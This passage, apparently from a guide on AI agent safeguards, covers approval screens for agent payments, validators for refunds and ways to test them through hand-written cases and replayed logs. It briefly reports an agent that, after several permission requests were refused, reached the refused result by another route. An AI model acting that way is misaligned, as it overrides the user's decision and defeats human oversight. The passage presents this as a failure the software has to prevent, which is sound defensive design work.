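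The wording of the prompt can therefore decide whether approval works. Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay Nordhaus Handels GmbH €3,840 for a delivery of kettles. The model selects the shop's landlord, Nordhaus Immobilien GmbH, by mistake. Both companies are on the approved list, and the amount is large enough to need the manager's approval. These are two versions of the approval screen:

| Screen with raw JSON | Screen with resolved values |
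|---|---|
| `"payee_id": "sup_2087"` | Payee: Nordhaus Immobilien GmbH, account ending 4471 |
| `"amount": 384000, "currency": "EUR"` | Amount: €3,840.00 |
| `"environment": "live"` | Environment: production, sends real money |
| Nothing further | Earlier payments to this payee: monthly rent |
| Nothing further | If this is wrong: recovery may depend on the payee |

The manager has almost no chance of recognising `sup_2087` on the first screen but a fair chance of noticing the landlord's name on the second. Fixed code, not the model, has to fill in these values, as on AP2's approval screens.

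The last row follows *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, which recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that technical users can judge a request from raw commands, but other people typically can't.

When a user refuses a request, the software also has to stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If the manager rejects the payment to the landlord, the software should block other payments to that account for the rest of the task, whatever tool the agent uses.

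Fewer prompts would help people read the ones that remain. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first applying rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and asking a person about the rest. A sandbox, which confines an agent to a restricted area, can also make many prompts unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

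A person who reviews all 10,000 of the shop's refunds finds one bad request in every 200. If the shop sends that person only the 147 requests the validator refused, about one in three is bad, so reading them carefully seems worthwhile. The drawback is that the reviewer never sees the 2.5 bad requests the validator missed.

### How to test a validator

A developer can test a validator without running a model, by writing the tool calls by hand and comparing each decision with the expected one. With the kettle shop's limits of €150 without approval and €500 with it, useful tests include these:

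| Type | Request | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | 14999, 15000 and 15001, each for an item that cost exactly that much | Allow the first two and refer the third to a person |
| Swapped identifier | `ord_1052`, the coffee grinder, when the customer wrote about the kettle | Refuse |
| Another customer's identifier | Order 1048, which belongs to a neighbour | Refuse with "not found" |
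| Wrong unit | 38 or 385000 for the €38.50 kettle | Refuse both |
| Currency without cents | 385000 for an item that cost ¥3,850 | Refuse |
| Missing field | No `currency`, then `null`, then an empty string | Refuse all three |
| Failed lookup | A correct refund while the order database is off | Refuse |
| Correct request | 3850 for the kettle, to the original card | Allow |

The three versions of a missing field are worth testing separately, because code often treats them differently. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026), a set of tests for agents written in Java, has a check for permitted values that skips any field that is `null`, so a missing currency passes unless another rule requires the field.

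A test set should also include correct requests, especially ones a strict rule might refuse. Gupta used 30 faulty records of agents' tool calls and 25 acceptable ones, including an extra but harmless lookup and an unusual but permitted value. The validator classified all 55 correctly. Gupta wrote both the cases and the validator, so the result shows that the code does what he intended, but it doesn't show how the code would perform on real requests.

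Replaying past requests can reveal mistakes nobody thought to write a test for. The new validator checks each logged request and saves its decision without sending anything to the provider. The developer then reads the cases where the old and new decisions differ. The log has to include the records the validator checks against, as they stood when each request was made. If the validator uses today's balances, it will refuse correct refunds because the shop has already paid them.

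Yu and colleagues caught a serious mistake by replaying past conversations. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check. In the replay, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully, and the software flagged it.

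The software flagged only rules that refused at least 90% of such calls to a tool, so it missed the rule against cabin upgrades. A person should read a sample of refusals from every rule, even those that refuse few requests. Replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the recorded conversation continues as if the refusal hadn't happened.

Past requests are much better for measuring false blocks than misses. If a validator allows 3,000 correct requests in a row, the shop can be 95% confident that the validator's false-block rate is below about 0.1%, assuming that future requests are similar. But at 50 bad requests per 10,000, a log of 2,000 requests contains only about ten bad ones. A validator that stops all ten could still miss up to 26% of bad requests, at the same confidence level. The shop has to add bad requests, for example by taking real refunds and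 changing one field in each.

Finally, the developer can check the tests by switching off one rule at a time, much as Yu and colleagues did with the code that checks their rules. If the developer removes the shop's €150 limit and every test still passes, no test covers that limit.
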